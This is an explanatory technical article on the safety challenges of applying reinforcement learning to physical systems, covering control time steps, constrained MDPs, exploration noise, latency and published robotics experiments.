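# Why reinforcement learning is hard to make safe in physical systems

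## How reinforcement learning works, and what a physical environment changes

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a controller, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Unlike supervised learning, which trains on examples that include the right answer, it gives the agent only the rewards that follow its own actions. Richard Bellman formulated the underlying decision problem in 1957, Andrew Barto and colleagues extended it to learning in 1983, and in the 2010s researchers combined it with deep neural networks, which led to programs that mastered Atari games and Go. Losing a game does no physical harm, but a wrong move by a robot, a vehicle or an industrial plant can break equipment or injure people, so engineers who want to use the method in these systems need some assurance about what the controller will not do.

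Four properties of physical systems make that assurance hard to give. A physical controller acts only at fixed sampling times, but the machine keeps moving between them. The controller cannot learn by making dangerous mistakes. The environment changes until the learned behaviour fails or, if the agent is still learning, collapses. Real hardware is random in ways that a simulator is not.

### The learning loop

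Suppose a small wheeled robot starts two metres from a wall and has to stop within ten centimetres of it without touching it. Every 0.1 seconds (the time step), the robot measures its distance from the wall and its speed (the state) and either drives or brakes (the action). It receives a reward of 1 when it comes to rest inside the ten-centimetre zone and 0 otherwise. Each run, called an episode, ends when the robot stops in the zone or collides with the wall. The rule that turns each state into an action is the policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network.

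The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. To meet this assumption, the robot's state includes its speed as well as its distance from the wall, because a robot 50 centimetres from the wall at full speed has a different future from one standing still there.

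The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each one shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step it lies ahead:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives numbers that fit the robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the return is slightly higher when the robot reaches the wall sooner. Discounting can therefore favour some recklessness. Suppose that braking later saves two steps but sometimes makes the robot hit the wall. Braking later still has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below about 2 per cent. An agent that had learned its task perfectly would brake later, and under the formula this would not be an error.

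The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that is 20 steps, or two seconds for a robot with a 0.1-second time step. On a machine that acts more often, the same discount factor gives a shorter horizon in seconds.

Most algorithms rest on one or both of two functions. The value function $V$ gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and the Q-function gives the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

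$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s, \pi\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi\Big]$$

When the robot is five centimetres from the wall at full speed, $V$ is zero under every policy, because no action can stop it in time. A little further out, $V$ may still be high while the Q-values of driving and braking differ greatly. The difference $Q - V$, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

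To learn these values the agent has to explore, which means trying actions that it does not yet believe to be best. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the robot takes about one random action a second, just as often beside the wall as in the middle of the room. The 2024 overview criticises the method for exploring equally in every state, however much the agent already knows there.

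### Two ways to improve a policy

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, improves a policy by way of the Q-function. The agent keeps an estimate of $Q$ for each action in each state, mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and after every step moves the estimate towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, according to the agent's current estimates. Computing it requires no model of the robot's physics. The estimates provably converge to the correct ones if the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every state again and again. Taken literally, this requires the robot to accelerate into the wall from five centimetres away many times. Real distances and speeds are continuous, so a neural network has to replace the table, and the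 proof no longer applies. Each update also shifts the estimates for neighbouring states, including those used to compute the next target, and errors can compound until the estimates diverge. To counter this, designers compute targets from a copy of the network that they freeze for a while. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2024 proof that learning converges for networks that are wide enough and whose outputs stay bounded, so divergence is a risk of common designs rather than inherent in the method. Using the highest estimate in the target also introduces bias, because it favours actions that random error makes look better than they are.

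Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, described a loop in which the agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantage $A$ of each action it took, changes the network so that better-than-usual actions become more probable, and then collects fresh data with the new policy. Experience from the old policy is a poor guide to a very different new one, so PPO takes away the incentive for large changes. For each action it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the probability under the new policy and the probability under the old one, and it maximises the average of

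$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

With PPO's clipped objective, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain, but changes for the worse still count in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, below the random policy, because training went badly wrong on one of the seven tasks. To explore, PPO has the network output a probability distribution centred on its preferred action, and the robot draws its action from that distribution. Each simulated run took a million time steps, which for the wall robot would mean about 28 hours of continuous driving.

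### What a simulator grants

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, contrast real systems with a perfect simulator, where the agent sees everything, latency is zero, bad actions have no consequences and the dynamics are often deterministic. The wall robot loses all of these advantages when it moves from simulation to the physical world.

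Fixed sampling times are an obstacle in physical systems. A simulator computes the next state only after the policy has delivered an action, however long the network takes, but a real robot keeps moving in the meantime, usually under its last command. At one metre per second, it covers ten centimetres in a single time step, the full width of the zone it is supposed to stop in.

A simulator can also return a crashed robot, undamaged, to its starting height of two metres, and it can run a thousand copies in parallel. On hardware, somebody has to pick the robot up and repair it, so the agent cannot practise by making dangerous mistakes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms assume the agent can eventually get from any state back to any other, which is false for a machine that cannot recover from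 a catastrophic action. The need for data makes this worse. According to the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), most algorithms need millions of interactions, and naive exploration can end in collisions, falls or unsafe torques.

Physical systems are also less predictable than a deterministic simulator, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. A real wheel can slip on a patch of dust, and a real range sensor returns slightly different readings from the same spot. Designers can add noise to a simulator, but they can only include the kinds of variation they anticipate.

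Finally, a physical environment changes over time, while a simulator stays the same. The robot's tyres wear, its battery weakens, or somebody lays a carpet, and a policy that once braked in time can later hit the wall. This obstacle overlaps with randomness. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that a robot usually has no measurement of the wear on its motors and joints, and that such hidden causes can appear either as change over time, as when a pump loses efficiency, or as chance, as when each robot in a fleet behaves a little differently.

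### Three meanings of "safe"

The 2 per cent bargain suggests keeping safety apart from reward. The constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, does this by adding a separate cost $c$ and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Let the cost be 1 when the robot hits the wall and 0 otherwise, and set $d = 0.01$. Without discounting, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so it permits individual accidents. If the cost measures damage instead, the average can stay under the limit despite one ruinous crash, provided there are enough clean runs. Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for only 0.0066, so a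 policy that hits the wall 50 seconds into every episode also stays under the limit.

The formulation is nevertheless popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one sum with an adjustable weight. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places it at the lowest of three levels of safety, together with simple penalties, as a method that encourages the robot to respect a constraint.

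A stricter meaning of "safe" caps the probability of a violation. The wording matters a good deal here. One can demand that each time step be safe with probability $p$, as Brunke and colleagues do, or that the whole episode contain no unsafe state except with some small probability, which is the version in Wachi and colleagues' survey:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\text{the robot enters an unsafe state at any step}\big] \le \delta$$

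If a robot is safe with probability 99.9 per cent at each step and failures are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. Limiting the probability of any violation over the whole episode rules this out, but is hard to optimise directly. Researchers often rely instead on the fact that the probability of any unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit on the average cost can therefore also limit that probability, provided that the cost counts unsafe steps and is not discounted.

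The strictest safety constraint requires the cost to stay within its threshold at every step with probability 1. Control barrier functions, a tool from control theory, aim at this. A related version allows a fixed total amount of damage per episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example that an ordinary policy, which depends only on the current state, cannot solve this version optimally. If one action earns reward but causes a unit of damage, the best behaviour is to take it until the allowance runs out and then stop, so the agent must remember how much damage has already occurred. The paper therefore adds the remaining allowance to the state.

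Brunke and colleagues stress that even a guarantee that a robot will "never" do something can only come from the assumptions built into the statement of the problem. For example, a proof that a robot never touches the wall may assume a certain braking distance. That proof does not cover the same robot on a wet floor, where it needs more distance to stop.

### Safe in the end, or safe throughout

Each of the three meanings can apply to the finished policy alone or to every action the agent takes while learning. The difference is unimportant in a simulator, but on hardware it can determine whether the robot gets through training undamaged. Castellano and colleagues note that the usual algorithms for constrained MDPs typically meet their constraints only in the limit of long training and may violate them an unbounded number of times before then.

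*safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite for robot control, shows how comparing only finished policies can hide differences in constraint violations during training. Two controllers that began with an inaccurate physical model and corrected it from data needed far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer, a component that corrects unsafe actions, to reduce their violations. After training, all three respected the constraints about equally well. Plain PPO also reduced its violations but did not match the two model-based controllers. The 2019 paper on real-world challenges recommends counting violations separately for each constraint and plotting the counts both during training and in operation.

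### The nine challenges

The four obstacles condense a list of nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of real systems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, named the challenges in 2019, and their list has shaped much of the discussion since. The 2020 study reordered the list, formally defined every challenge except explainability, and built simulated tasks in which two strong algorithms failed quickly under mild versions of the challenges. The table follows the 2020 order.

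| Challenge | Obstacle it falls under |
|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from limited samples | No practice of dangerous mistakes |
| Unknown or large delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | Fixed sampling times |
| Many-dimensional states and actions | None |
| Constraints that the system should never or rarely violate | No practice of dangerous mistakes |
| Partial observability, which looks like change or chance | Changing environment; random hardware |
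| Rewards with several aims or a poor specification | None |
| Computing actions quickly enough | Fixed sampling times |
| Learning offline from the logs of another controller | None directly |
| Policies that operators can understand | None |

Poorly specified rewards and opaque policies can cause accidents, but they do so as readily in software as in machines. Offline learning is a less clear case. Logs let an agent learn without dangerous practice on the hardware, but the 2019 paper notes that a system that has run well has hardly any safety violations in its logs. A log of careful driving contains few collisions, so the wall robot could learn little from it about when it is too late to brake.

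## How the time step changes what an agent learns

Hardware sets the time step of a physical controller. A camera delivers a fixed number of frames per second, a motor takes time to respond to a command, and the onboard computer can run the policy network only so many times per second. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put the interval between actions at milliseconds for a robot and minutes for heating or cooling a building.

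Faster hardware can make learning worse, even though it lets a controller act more often and correct its errors sooner. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) reports that standard deep Q-learning methods got worse on several simulated control tasks as the time step shrank. The time step also affects the discount factor, the reward, the Q-function, exploration and the size of learning updates. Doubling a robot's control frequency without adjusting the learning algorithm therefore changes the problem the algorithm has to solve.

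### Discount and reward

Tallec and colleagues describe the machine by a function $F(s,a)$, the rate at which its state changes in state $s$ under action $a$. A controller with time step $\delta t$ observes the state, picks an action and holds it for $\delta t$ seconds. Each value of $\delta t$ turns the same machine into a different MDP, and two corrections keep the task the same:

$$\gamma_{\delta t} = \gamma^{\delta t}, \qquad r_{\delta t} = r\,\delta t$$

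Here $\gamma$ is the discount per second and $r$ the reward per second.

Without the first correction, a faster controller looks less far ahead in time. A discount of 0.99 per step gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 10 Hz (ten actions a second) but 0.1 seconds at 1000 Hz. For the wall robot, the reward 1.5 seconds away is worth 0.86 at 10 Hz. At 1000 Hz, it is 1,500 steps away and worth less than a millionth, so the agent has practically no reason to approach the wall. A collision penalty would shrink in the same way. At one metre per second, the agent would give the penalty real weight only in the last ten centimetres or so, which may be too late to brake. Keeping the 10-second horizon at 1000 Hz requires raising the discount per step to about 0.9999.

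The second correction matters for rewards that build up continuously, such as a reward for moving forward. An agent that receives one unit at every step collects 10 units a second at 10 Hz and 1,000 at 1,000 Hz. The returns its network has to predict then differ by a factor of 100, even if the robot moves the same way.

### Why the Q-function collapses into the value function

Both corrections are easy to make, but they do not fix Q-learning, because the Q-function compares actions that last a single step, and an action that lasts only a millisecond changes little.

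The proof takes three steps. After one time step, the new state is approximately

$$s' \approx s + F(s,a)\,\delta t$$

If the value function is smooth, the value of the new state also differs from that of the old one by an amount proportional to $\delta t$:

$$V(s') \approx V(s) + \nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a)\,\delta t$$

The Q-value is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of $s'$. Since $\gamma^{\delta t}$ is approximately $1 + \delta t \ln\gamma$, collecting the terms gives

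$$Q(s,a) \approx V(s) + \delta t\,\big[\,r(s,a) + \nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a) + V(s)\ln\gamma\,\big]$$

The action affects $Q(s,a)$ only through terms multiplied by the time step $\delta t$. As $\delta t$ goes to zero, $Q(s,a)$ approaches $V(s)$ for every action, and in the limit the Q-function contains no information about which action is better.

Suppose that in some state one action is better than another by 1 unit of reward per second, counting its effect on later rewards. The gap between their Q-values is then 0.1 at 10 Hz and 0.001 at 1000 Hz. If the network's estimate of this gap is off by 0.05, it still ranks the actions correctly at 10 Hz. At 1000 Hz the error is 50 times the gap, and the ranking is close to random. An exact Q-function would rank the actions correctly at any time step above zero, but a network has to be 100 times as accurate at 1000 Hz as at 10 Hz to rank them equally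 well.

The proof assumes that the value function changes smoothly, but it may not do so at the edge of a safe region. For the wall robot at full speed, $V$ drops to zero just beyond the last point at which it can still brake in time, so if the robot drives past that point in its next step, it loses all the remaining value at any control frequency. Tallec and colleagues describe a similar jump in a simulated pendulum that sometimes has to swing back and forth before it can reach its target, and they note that the differences between actions on such boundaries do not vanish as the time step shrinks. This is only partly reassuring for a safety engineer, because the exception covers only a thin strip of states. A robot moving at one metre per second can cross the last braking point within a single step only if it is less than 10 centimetres away at 10 Hz, or less than a millimetre away at 1000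 Hz. Outside that strip, the gap between driving and braking still shrinks with the time step.

### Why random actions average out

Short time steps also weaken exploration. With epsilon-greedy exploration, Tallec and colleagues proved, the machine's path converges to a path with no randomness in it as the time step shrinks:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (1-\epsilon)\,F(s,\pi(s)) + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[F(s,a)\big]$$

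The expectation is over the random actions. The machine behaves as if it applied a fixed blend of its usual action and the average random action.

When the wall robot's policy is to drive, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a random action is equally likely to be driving or braking, the robot brakes about 5 per cent of the time at any control frequency, or 50 milliseconds per second on average. At 10 Hz, the braking time per second has a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds, so the robot sometimes brakes noticeably and sometimes not at all. At 1000 Hz, the standard deviation is 7 milliseconds, so the robot brakes for almost the same time every second and the agent never learns what half a second of braking does. The higher frequency is also harder on the brake, which receives about 50 separate one-millisecond commands a second, compared with about one command every two seconds at 10 Hz.

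Tallec and colleagues address this by using noise that persists across time steps, instead of drawing a fresh random number at each one. The noise comes from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random quantity that drifts gradually and is continually pulled back towards zero. Its drift has a rate per second rather than per step, so it pushes the robot in one direction for a similar length of time at any control frequency. When the agent chooses among separate actions, it adds a separate process to the estimated advantage of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The drawback on a physical machine is that noise that lasts long enough to teach the agent something also carries the machine further from its usual behaviour.

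### Learning the advantage instead

Baird identified the collapse of Q-learning in 1994 and proposed a way around it called advantage updating, but tested it only on a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Tallec and colleagues adapted it to deep networks. Their agent learns the value function and a rescaled advantage separately:

$$A(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\delta t}$$

Dividing by the time step cancels the factor that made the differences vanish. In the example above, the gap between the two actions is 1 at both 10 Hz and 1000 Hz, so an error of 0.05 doesn't change which action ranks higher.

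$V$ and $A$ are not unique, because the network could move any amount from one to the other without changing $Q$. That amount is divided by $\delta t$ when it moves into $A$, so it could become very large at short time steps. Subtracting the network's output for the policy's own action prevents this by forcing that action's advantage to be exactly zero.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network. An agent that learns once per step makes 100 times as many updates per second at 1000 Hz as at 10 Hz. Tallec and colleagues proved that, among learning rates that scale as a power of the time step $\delta t$, only one proportional to $\delta t$ works as the time step approaches zero. If the learning rate shrinks faster than the time step, the network stays at its starting values. If it shrinks more slowly, the network's parameters can become infinite within an arbitrarily short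 time.

They compared the resulting algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, with two standard methods in simulation, averaging over five runs. For continuous actions, the standard method was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value. They gave the standard methods the corrected discount factor, so short-sightedness cannot explain their failures. A second version of these methods, which also had rescaled rewards and learning rates, did slightly worse. Rescaling the settings of a Q-learning algorithm was therefore not enough while the network still had to learn $Q$ itself.

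| Simulated task | Deep Advantage Updating | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Robust to the time step | More variable as training went on, at short time steps |
| Bipedal Walker | Robust | Performance varied with the time step |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | Robust | Worse at shorter time steps |
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged runner) | Not clearly invariant | Worse at shorter time steps |
| Cartpole (pole balanced on a cart) | Too noisy to interpret | Too noisy to interpret |

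Tallec and colleagues suggest that Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, breaks the smoothness assumption. It can settle into poor ways of moving, such as on its head or back, and the value function jumps at the borders between them. If Tallec and colleagues are right, the method is weakest on bodies that can fall into a bad position and stay there, which includes most legged robots.

Two things limit how far the theory applies to hardware. The agents learned from a memory of past steps that held the same number of steps at every control frequency. A memory of a million steps covers 28 hours of experience at 10 Hz but only 17 minutes at 1000 Hz, so the method was not strictly invariant to the time step even in these tests. The learning-rate rule also assumes a deterministic machine. If its behaviour is partly random, the updates become noisier as the time step shrinks, and with RMSProp, the optimiser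 used in the experiments, the right learning rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta t}$ instead.

### What is known about PPO

Tallec and colleagues did not test PPO, the algorithm behind many walking robots. They wrote that PPO and similar methods may be invariant to the time step with specific settings, and that testing this would need a separate study. There are reasons to expect some trouble at short time steps. PPO does not compare Q-values, but it relies on estimated advantages, and the true advantage of a single action shrinks with the time step, as it does in Q-learning. PPO also draws fresh noise at every step, which should average out much as epsilon-greedy exploration does.

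In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground under joystick commands, with control rates of 50 Hz and 20 Hz. The 50 Hz policies averaged a reward between 30 and 31, and the 20 Hz policies averaged about 2.4 points less. The five training runs at 20 Hz ended with rewards from 21.5 to 31.7, so the best matched the 50 Hz policies and the worst earned almost a third less.

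The experiment shows that PPO can work with a step 2.5 times as long, but not reliably. It does not isolate the effect of the time step, because all agents shared the same hyperparameters. If these included the discount per step, the 20 Hz policies were also trained with a time horizon 2.5 times as long in seconds. The experiment also does not test the collapse that Tallec and colleagues described, which would appear at much higher frequencies, where the step is too short. The weakness at 20 Hz suggests that the step was too long.

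### When steps are too long

A controller with long time steps can easily distinguish the effects of its actions, because each action has plenty of time to influence the system. However, it cannot correct an action until the step is over.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the effect of acting less often by making agents repeat each action. The agent chose an action from the current observation, and the simulator applied it for $k$ steps before the agent chose again, as would happen if the computer were too slow to process every observation. They trained two algorithms, D4PG (a descendant of DDPG) and DMPO, this way on four simulated bodies. Both generally did worse as $k$ increased, even though they had all of training to adapt.

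The number of observed quantities and actions did not predict which body's performance would drop most when actions were repeated. The four-legged robot, with 78 observed quantities and 12 actions, coped better than the two-legged walker, with 18 and 6, or the cart that has to swing up and balance a pole, with 5 and 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues believe this is because the four-legged robot is the most stable of the four bodies and the humanoid the least.

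Suppose a pole one metre long, with all its weight at the top, starts at rest with a tilt of one degree from upright. If nobody corrects it, the tilt is 1.05 degrees after 0.1 seconds, 2.5 degrees after half a second and about 11 degrees after a full second. Holding an action for one more step adds very little error when the steps are short, but the error grows faster than the length of the hold. By contrast, a slightly wrong command to a four-legged robot that is standing still mostly just leaves it standing in a slightly wrong position.

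Tallec and colleagues' proofs contain a general version of this. They bound the distance between the path of a machine under continuous control and its path when the controller holds each action for $\delta t$ by

$$\delta t\,\frac{C}{K}\,e^{Kt}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $K$ measures how strongly the machine's motion reacts to small differences in its state. The error is proportional to the time step, but the factor multiplying it can grow exponentially with time. This is an upper limit, and a stable machine may stay far below it.

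Still, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed stability as an explanation but did not test it, for instance by making one body more or less stable and repeating the experiment. A separate benchmark in the same study gives the explanation some indirect support. In its medium setting, which held each action for two steps and also added delays, noise, faulty sensors and changes to the body, D4PG's score fell from 999 to 268 on the four-legged robot, from 860 to 175 on the cart, from 983 to 75 on the two-legged walker and from 934 to about 1 on the humanoid. This ranking fits the stability explanation, but the combined disturbances make it impossible to tell how much of the loss came from repeated actions.

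### Running a policy at a rate it was not trained for

In all the experiments so far, the agent trained and acted at the same rate. But a robot can also run a policy at a different rate from the one it was trained at, for example because an engineer has moved the policy to a slower computer or a different arm. The policy isn't retrained at the new rate, so it keeps issuing commands whose effects have changed.

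*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of running a fixed policy at the wrong rate on a simulated robot arm. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They had trained at 20 Hz and received no information that the rate had changed. Because they learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards, the results are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

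Pooled over eight models, the success rate was 93 per cent at the original 20 Hz, 79 per cent at 50 Hz and 15 per cent at 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues had predicted that changing the rate would do little damage, and they kept the failed prediction in their record. They examined two of the models more closely on a smaller set of trials. The table gives each model's success rate as a share of its success rate at 20 Hz.

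| Control frequency | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 Hz | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 25 Hz | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50 Hz | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 100 Hz | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Much of the damage at low rates comes from overshoot. The policies command relative movements, such as "five centimetres to the left". At 20 Hz the arm completes only about 17 per cent of each movement before the next command arrives, and the policies learned to compensate by commanding movements close to the five-centimetre maximum. At 5 Hz the arm has four times as long and completes about 64 per cent, so each command moves it nearly four times as far as at 20 Hz. In one replayed sequence of eight commands, the arm travelled 4.8 centimetres at 20 Hz and 17.4 centimetres at 5 Hz. This was one sequence from one task, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the overshoot usually is.

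A policy's success also depends on how often it receives new images. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight commands for every set of images, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. When Cui and colleagues kept the interval between images at 0.4 seconds, its success at 5 Hz rose from 0.10 to 0.80 of normal. Giving it four times as long to finish the task raised its success only to 0.21. π0.5, which receives new images after every five commands, lost less at 5 Hz. Extra time raised its success from 0.50 to 0.80 of normal, and more frequent images raised it to 0.89. π0.5 also relied on frequent images at high rates, and its success at 100 Hz fell from 0.93 to 0.49 of normal when it had to execute ten commands per set of images.

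Part of this carries over to reinforcement learning. A command held four times as long moves the arm further whether the policy learned from rewards or from demonstrations, and any policy that outputs relative movements has learned movement sizes suited to the old time step. These experiments can't show how much performance a policy trained by reinforcement learning would lose.

### Letting the policy choose its own timing

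If short steps hide the differences between actions and long steps delay corrections, a controller could use both. TARC, the method that Sukhija and colleagues compared with PPO at fixed rates, has the policy output an action together with the number of basic time steps for which to hold it. During training, the policy pays a fixed cost $c$ for each decision, so the reward for an action $a$ held for $n$ steps is

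$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a) \;-\; c$$

A larger penalty for each decision makes the policy decide less often. Designers can also limit the average number of decisions and let the algorithm adjust the penalty until the policy stays within the limit. This is a constrained MDP that limits computation rather than damage.

Holding actions for longer also counteracts the collapse of the Q-function. If one action earns 1 unit of reward per second more than another, the difference between their Q-values is 0.001 when the agent holds them for a millisecond and 0.1 when it holds them for a tenth of a second. Random actions also average out more slowly when each lasts a tenth of a second. These effects may partly explain why variable action durations can improve learning, as Sukhija and colleagues report from earlier research.

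On the simulated Go1, TARC's reward was equivalent to that of PPO at 50 Hz, within a 5 per cent margin the researchers had set in advance, although TARC made fewer than half as many decisions, averaging about 20 Hz. Its average reward was not clearly higher than that of PPO at a constant 20 Hz, but its five training runs all ended between 29.7 and 30.6. The benefit came from when the policy made its decisions. It acted at 16.7 Hz while the robot stood still, and when somebody pushed the robot, the rate rose to 50 Hz until it recovered.

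With a strict budget of 60 per cent or more of the full decision rate, the robot's reward was as good as that of PPO at 50 Hz, but with a budget of 30 or 40 per cent it fell below. This is slightly at odds with the equivalence result, in which the policy with a fixed cost averaged about 40 per cent of the full rate. Forcing a policy to meet an exact budget may reduce its reward more than letting it settle on a rate by itself.

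Sukhija and colleagues then ran the policies on physical robots without further training. In three 20-second scenarios, the Go1 earned more reward than with a 50 Hz policy, while making about 365 decisions per 1,000 steps. A radio-controlled car, which had to spin 180 degrees and park, did about as well as with a fixed rate of 30 Hz, but its throttle commands changed 21 per cent less in total, which should reduce wear. With only five runs per policy, the car test could have missed a modest difference in reward.

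The policy cannot respond to anything that happens while it is holding an action. At 16.7 Hz, each hold lasts 60 milliseconds, so a push just after a decision can act on the robot for that long before the policy can respond. In event-triggered control, an older approach, the controller computes a new action as soon as the machine violates a stability condition that an engineer specified in advance. TARC learns its timing from reward, so it needs no such condition, but its timing also has no guarantee of stability.

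## What happens between one action and the next

A machine keeps moving while its controller computes the next action. Latency is the time between measuring the state and applying the action computed from it. It includes the time needed for the camera to deliver an image, the policy network to process it, and the motor to respond, as well as for a check of the command in some systems. If the wall robot drives at one metre per second with a latency of 100 milliseconds, each command is computed for a position ten centimetres behind the robot.

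Latency and the time step are separate quantities. A robot can issue 50 commands a second and still base each one on a measurement that is 100 milliseconds old.

### Loss from learning, inaction and delay

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, compared an agent with an ideal policy that responds instantly at every step of the environment. The reward that the agent loses relative to this ideal is its regret. In real time, they proved, the regret is a sum of three separate losses:

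$$\Delta_{\text{real time}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The agent loses reward while learning because it has to explore and makes mistakes, as it would in a simulator that waits for it. It also loses reward through inaction, whenever it has no action ready for a step and the machine falls back on a default behaviour, such as repeating the last command or standing still. Finally, it loses reward through delay, because an action is based on an old observation by the time it arrives.

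Let $t$ be the running time, $\tau_{\text{env}}$ the length of an environment step, $\tau_{\text{act}}$ the time between two of the agent's actions, and $\tau_{\text{net}}$ the time the network takes to compute one action (the inference time). In the worst environment for each loss, the losses grow at least in proportion to

$$\Delta_{\text{learn}}:\ \sqrt{\frac{t}{\tau_{\text{act}}}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{inaction}}:\ \frac{t}{\tau_{\text{act}}}\cdot\frac{\tau_{\text{act}}-\tau_{\text{env}}}{\tau_{\text{env}}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{delay}}:\ \frac{t}{\tau_{\text{act}}}\Big(1-p^{\lceil \tau_{\text{net}}/\tau_{\text{env}}\rceil}\Big)$$

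where $p$ measures how predictable the environment is. The learning loss grows with the square root of the number of actions, so the loss per action fades as the agent gains experience. The inaction loss grows in proportion to time. An agent that has learned everything there is to learn still loses the same amount every second.

If an environment step lasts 20 milliseconds and the network needs 100 milliseconds to compute an action, an agent that finishes computing one action before starting on the next acts in 10 of the 50 steps in each second. The default behaviour fills the other 40. To prove their bound, Riemer and colleagues constructed a machine that earns one unit of reward after each step in which the agent acts and nothing after a default step. This agent would lose 40 of the 50 available units every second on that machine, however good its policy.

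A faster network would help, but so would more copies of the same network. Five copies on five processors, each starting 20 milliseconds after the one before, together produce an action every 20 milliseconds, so every step gets one. If all five started together, they would also finish together, and four of the five actions would be overwritten. Riemer and colleagues give two ways to stagger the copies. Spacing them by the longest inference time keeps the actions regular but can take more processors, whereas spacing them by the average time takes fewer processors but makes the gaps between actions uneven.

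Some policies fill the gaps by outputting several commands at once, as the robot-arm models in the previous section did. Riemer and colleagues object that this builds the delay into the policy and makes learning harder, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A robot that can only drive or brake has 2 options for one step but 32 for a sequence of five steps.

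### Why randomness makes delay costly

Staggering removes the inaction, but each action is still based on an observation five steps old. The effect of this delay depends on $p$, the probability of the most likely next state, measured at the state and action where that probability is lowest. The delay factor $1-p^5$ is zero in a deterministic environment, where $p$ is 1, and rises to 0.05 for $p = 0.99$ and 0.41 for $p = 0.9$.

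The table adds the inaction and delay losses for the example, in reward lost per second out of 50. The two bounds come from different worst-case machines, so their sum indicates the size of the losses but does not predict them for any real system.

| Predictability $p$ | One network, one action at a time | Five staggered copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 40.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 20 |

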